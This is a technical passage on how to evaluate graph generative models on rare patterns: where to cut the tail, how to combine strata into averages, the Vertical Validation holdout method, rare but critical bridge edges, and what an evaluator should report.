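Once an evaluator has a list of patterns and the frequency of each, the next step is to decide where the head ends and the tail begins. Researchers use at least four rules:

- A share of the list. Yamada and Sugiyama put the least common 10% of patterns in the tail.
- Absolute support, such as every pattern found in fewer than 10% of graphs.
- The number of training examples. Gupta, Dollár and Girshick (2019), in *LVIS*, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, call a category rare if it appears in 1 to 10 training images, common at 11 to 100 and frequent above that. ImageNet-LT's few-shot classes follow the same idea, with a cutoff of 20.
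- A share of total frequency. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, a set of factual questions for language models, rank films by their votes on the website IMDb. The most popular films, which together hold a third of all votes, form the head. The least popular, which hold the last third, form the tail.

These rules can disagree about the same generator. Suppose 500 training graphs contain ten patterns:

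| Pattern | Support | Training graphs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 300 |
| B | 50% | 250 |
| C | 30% | 150 |
| D | 24% | 120 |
| E | 12% | 60 |
| F | 9% | 45 |
| G | 7% | 35 |
| H | 5% | 25 |
| I | 2% | 10 |
| J | 1% | 5 |

A generator reproduces nine of the patterns at the right frequency but never produces pattern I, and the generated sample is large enough to rule out chance. The evaluator accepts a missing mass of up to 10% in the tail.

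| Rule for the tail | Patterns in the tail | Missing mass in the tail | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least common 10% of the list | J | 0% | Pass |
| Support below 10% | F to J | 8% | Pass |
| At most 10 training graphs | I and J | 67% | Fail |
| Last third of total frequency | C to J | 2% | Pass |

If the generator lost J instead of I, it would also fail under the first rule, with a missing mass of 100%.

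The share-of-list rule always gives a tail, but which patterns fall in it depends on what else is on the list. For example, a 10% mining threshold would remove patterns F to J before the evaluator made any cut, so nobody would notice that pattern I was missing.

The training-example rule depends on the size of the training set. With 5,000 graphs instead of 500, pattern I would occur in 100 graphs and pattern J in 50, and the rare group would be empty. Gupta and colleagues saw a smaller effect of this kind when the share of rare categories shrank as annotators added images. The number of examples is still probably the best guide to how hard a pattern was to learn, while support determines how many generated graphs the evaluator needs. Publishing both for every pattern lets readers choose their own cutoffs.

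The total-frequency rule suits rare patterns least. It puts 99.94% of the films in Sun and colleagues' data in the tail. If each group holds exactly a third of the total frequency, the plain average of the three missing masses equals the missing mass over the whole list, so averaging gives rare patterns no extra weight.

### Three averages, three winners

An evaluator still has to combine the strata to rank generators. Suppose three generators learn from the same 500 graphs and the evaluator uses the *LVIS* cut points, so A to D are frequent, E to H are common, and I and J are rare.

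| Generator | Patterns lost | Missing mass, frequent | Missing mass, common | Missing mass, rare | Frequency-weighted average | Equal-weight average | Worst stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | 0% | 0% | 67% | **1%** | 22% | 67% |
| 2 | E | 0% | 36% | 0% | 6% | **12%** | 36% |
| 3 | F and J | 0% | 27% | 33% | 5% | 20% | **33%** |

Each column on the right has a different winner. The frequency-weighted average equals the missing mass over the whole list, so losing I barely changes it. The equal-weight average counts the rare stratum as much as the frequent one, although the frequent stratum's total frequency is 55 times as large. The worst-stratum score depends only on the largest failure.

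The three summaries also differ greatly for real models. For Yamada and Sugiyama's language model on the NCI1 benchmark, they are 0.6%, 6.7% and 19.9%, although sampling noise could explain the last figure.

Taking the worst stratum also adds bias. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) studies summaries of how unevenly a model performs across groups, and finds that noise in the group scores inflates every summary it considers. Similarly, if three strata are equally good and their scores are equally noisy, the worst of the three will look worse than it is by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten strata, the bias is about 1.5 standard deviations. This can be corrected by also taking the worst stratum in each bootstrap resample and comparing the generator with those values.

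Averages within a stratum can also hide failures. In *No One Left Behind*, Du and Wu (2023) examined image classifiers trained with five published methods on CIFAR-100 at an imbalance ratio of 100. Mean accuracy ranged from 42% to 51%, but every method recognised at least one class no more than 5% of the time. Some few-shot classes also did better than classes with far more training images, so a good average for the few-shot group could hide a class that had failed completely.

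They recommend the harmonic mean of the per-class accuracies. It belongs to a family that *Reviving Undersampling for Long-Tailed Learning* (2024) writes as

M_p = ((x₁^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The power mean is the ordinary average when p = 1 and the harmonic mean when p = −1, and it approaches the lowest value as p falls towards minus infinity. For two classes with accuracies of 0.1 and 0.9, the ordinary average is 0.5, the harmonic mean is 0.18 and the lowest value is 0.1.

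Du and Wu retrained the last layer of the best of the five classifiers to improve a related average, then combined the old and new versions. This raised the lowest class accuracy from 5% to 15% and reduced mean accuracy by 1.4 points. The lowest of 100 class accuracies is noisy with only 100 test images per class, but ten more correct images in the worst class is probably more than luck.

The harmonic mean is zero whenever any value is zero. Even a perfect generator often misses a few tail patterns by chance, so a harmonic mean over individual patterns would be useless. It works better over strata. The harmonic mean of the shares kept in each stratum is 0.60, 0.84 and 0.77 for the three invented generators, which puts Generator 2 first, as the equal-weight average does.

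### Thinning the data on purpose

Counts of rare patterns are hard to evaluate because there are few real examples to compare them with. In *Vertical Validation*, Elkady, Bui and colleagues (2024) get around this by taking a region of the data with many graphs, making it rare in the training set, and using the removed graphs to test whether the generator can fill the gap.

The procedure has five steps:

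1. Choose a property of whole graphs, such as the average number of neighbours, and rank the graphs by it.
2. Divide the ranking into k equal parts and hold one out. The borders are gradual, and a small random share ε of the assignments ignores the ranking, so the training set keeps a few graphs from the held-out region. With k = 5, ε = 0.01 and the top part held out, it keeps just under 1% of the graphs at the very top.
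3. Train the generator on the remaining graphs and draw a sample from it.
4. Give each generated graph a weight, so that the chosen property has the same distribution in the weighted sample as in the held-out graphs. Generated graphs from the thinned region get large weights.
5. Compare the weighted sample with the held-out graphs on other properties. The score is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

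A sample with uneven weights is less informative than an evenly weighted sample of the same size. Its effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is a graph's weight. Elkady and colleagues generate graphs until this size reaches 1,000 or the number of held-out graphs, whichever is smaller.

The Vertical Validation paper first tested its method on artificial graphs, where the true distribution was known. It compared five stand-ins for generators: one copied training graphs, one copied them with a single edge changed, one sampled from the true distribution, and two sampled from slightly wrong distributions. With an ordinary random validation set, both copying methods scored better than the true distribution, whereas Vertical Validation ranked the true distribution first.

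The ordinary validation set did badly partly because it came from data that had already been thinned, so the true distribution was penalized for producing the removed graphs. A random validation set drawn from the full data would not have this fault. The test still shows that Vertical Validation can detect copying, which ordinary scores often reward.

They then compared real generators. GGAN is a generative adversarial network for graphs. Each community graph has two dense groups with few links between them. The scores are average KS statistics, so lower is better.

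| Test | DiGress | GDSS | GGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 molecules, top fifth by polar surface area held out | 0.274 | 0.171 | not tested |
| QM9 molecules, average over 20 held-out regions | 0.174 | 0.096 | not tested |
| Community graphs, average over 20 held-out regions | 0.567 | 0.510 | 0.17 |

In the first test, they also held out a second region for choosing between the models. The results there favoured GDSS too, and correctly predicted that DiGress would do better on one property, how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water.

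GDSS's lead on QM9 is a little surprising, since DiGress built rings much more reliably in Wang and colleagues' tests. The size of the lead is also doubtful, because the average score counts one difference twice. In the first test, each generator's scores for average degree and ring count are almost identical, presumably because most QM9 molecules have nine heavy atoms, and for those the number of rings fixes the average degree.

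The community collection has only 100 graphs, so each held-out region has about 25. Two samples of that size from the same distribution would have a KS statistic of roughly 0.2, so GGAN's 0.17 is about what a perfect generator would score. Elkady and colleagues acknowledge that the collection also contains repeated graphs.

Vertical Validation does not replace counting patterns. The KS statistic is still an aggregate score within the held-out region, so omitting a pattern found in 1% of the held-out graphs changes it by at most about 0.01. The weights also remove information about how often the generator produces graphs in that region. A generator that does so once in a thousand attempts would score well after enough sampling, as long as those graphs are the right ones.

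DiGress scored 0.568 on molecular weight with the single held-out region and 0.368 on average over the regions. The choice of property matters too. Elkady and colleagues suggest splitting on the property that correlates most with the others, because holding out a region of an unrelated property would leave the others unchanged. Using every region of every property meant training each generator 20 times.

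### Rare and important

A pattern can be rare and still matter a great deal. *Generative Myopia* (Siami, 2025) studies one example, the bridge, which is an edge whose removal splits a graph in two.

The main test uses two groups of eight nodes. Every node is joined to all the others in its group, and a single bridge joins the groups, which makes 57 edges. The task is to keep half the edges without disconnecting the graph. Siami assumes that the bridge appears in 5% of training graphs and every other edge in 95%.

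| How the edges are chosen | Connected graphs |
|---|---|
| At random | 46.0% |
| By frequency, standing in for an ordinary diffusion model | 0% |
| By frequency plus effective resistance | 89.6% |
| By effective resistance alone | 88.2% |

Effective resistance treats each edge as an electrical resistor and measures how much the connection between the edge's two ends depends on that edge. In this example, it is 1 for the bridge and 0.25 for every other edge.

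Siami calculated the edge scores in this test from the assumed frequencies, without a trained diffusion model, and kept the highest-scoring half. The bridge has the lowest frequency of the 57 edges, so the frequency rule always drops it, which is why its result is 0%. A model that included each edge at its training frequency would produce the bridge 5% of the time, as Siami's theorem predicts. Random choice does better because it keeps the bridge about half the time. The remaining failures, including those of the reweighted method, occur when some other node loses all its edges.

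Siami also simulated training with a single output that predicts whether the bridge is present. The output settled at 5%, which is correct for data in which the bridge occurs 5% of the time. Siami instead attributes this result to "gradient starvation", meaning that the many examples without a bridge outweigh the few that have one. When Siami gave the examples with a bridge 50 times the weight, the output reportedly rose to nearly 100%. The loss as described is lowest at an output of about 72%, so the simulation may have differed from the description.

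In this setup, 95% of the training graphs lack the bridge and are therefore disconnected. A generator whose graphs are disconnected 95% of the time matches its data, while the reweighted generator departs from it. The user may want that departure if the goal is connected graphs rather than a faithful copy of the training distribution. In that case, the evaluator should measure the share of connected graphs directly instead of trying to infer it from a tail score.

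The result also depends on what counts as a pattern. Suppose every real graph has a bridge, but in a different place each time. Each particular bridge edge is then rare, while "contains a bridge" has 100% support and belongs to the head. A generator that left out the bridges would fail on a pattern found in every real graph.

### The case for one score

A single score is still worth publishing. FID and MMD need no list of patterns, existing software computes them, and researchers can compare the results with years of published scores. An overall score is also less noisy than one for rare categories. Gupta and colleagues trained an object detector five times and measured its average precision, a detection quality score from 0 to 100. The mean was 21.0 overall, with a standard deviation of 0.17, and 3.2 on rare categories, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Relative to the mean, the standard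 deviation was over ten times larger for rare categories. The server for the *LVIS* challenge returns only the overall score, partly because that score ranks detectors more reliably and partly to avoid revealing which categories are in the test set.

The best argument for a single score is that rare patterns should count for little. If the aim is to match a distribution, a generator that gets only 0.5% of its graphs wrong is close to achieving it.

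That argument supports a penalty proportional to a pattern's share of the data, whereas the penalties in MMD and FID are roughly proportional to the square of that share. Missing mass over the whole list gives a single score with a proportional penalty, so an evaluator who accepts the argument should prefer it, or total variation, to MMD and FID.

A score with little noise can still hide a failure. With standard settings, one of Gupta and colleagues' detectors scored 14.8 overall but 0.8 on rare categories, even though the overall score weights all categories equally. When they trained the detector more often on images with rare categories, its score on those categories rose from 3.2 to 13.4, while its score on frequent ones fell from 27.7 to 27.1. The overall score rose by only 2.2 points, which doesn't show which categories improved.

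For some uses, rare cases matter most. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a medical imaging system that is accurate overall but consistently misses a rare, aggressive cancer. Elkady and colleagues make a similar point about drug discovery, where chemists want undiscovered molecules, which are likely to lie where known molecules are sparse. Someone who generates extra images of a rare class to train a classifier already has plenty of images of the common classes. These users should choose between generators by the tail score and use the aggregate score mainly to check that nothing has gone badly wrong elsewhere. For someone who wants ordinary pictures, the aggregate score is probably enough.

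### What to publish

Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, consider how to score an AI system separately for different groups of people. Many of their recommendations carry over to patterns. They stress that evaluators should document their choices, because the choice of groups and data affects the result. For a generator, a full report would include:

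- The aggregate score, with the score that real data get at the same sample size. *Beyond Flat Walks* prints a column for a sample of training graphs beside the generators and leaves it out of the ranking.
- Every pattern's support in the reference and generated samples, and the number of training examples that contain it.
- The cut points and the number of patterns in each stratum.
- The missing mass of each stratum beside its bootstrap baseline, and also the surplus, meaning patterns that are much more common in the generated sample than in the real data.
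- The sampling settings and the variation between samples and between trained copies. *Beyond Flat Walks* gives the spread over three samples from one trained model, which leaves out differences between training runs.
- Separate results for new graphs or images, with the share of the output that qualified. *Beyond Flat Walks* keeps duplicates among the new graphs so that repetition remains visible.
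- The meaning of "valid". *Discrete Diffusion for Large Graph Generation via Structural Candidate Restriction* explains that its validity score covers only whether a graph is well formed, not whether its bonds are chemically possible.
- The size of each pattern, since larger patterns tend to be both rarer and harder to build. Barocas and colleagues recommend scoring each combination of such factors separately, which here would mean comparing common and rare patterns of the same size.
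- Direct tests for any pattern that matters for the intended use, such as connectedness or a particular ring system, with the rate that the user needs.

Barocas and colleagues also distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for possible problems, from confirmatory ones, which test a hypothesis stated in advance. Searching dozens of strata for the worst one is exploratory, and some stratum will usually look bad by chance. To confirm the failure, the evaluator should fix the pattern list and cut points, draw a new sample from the generator, and score that stratum again.
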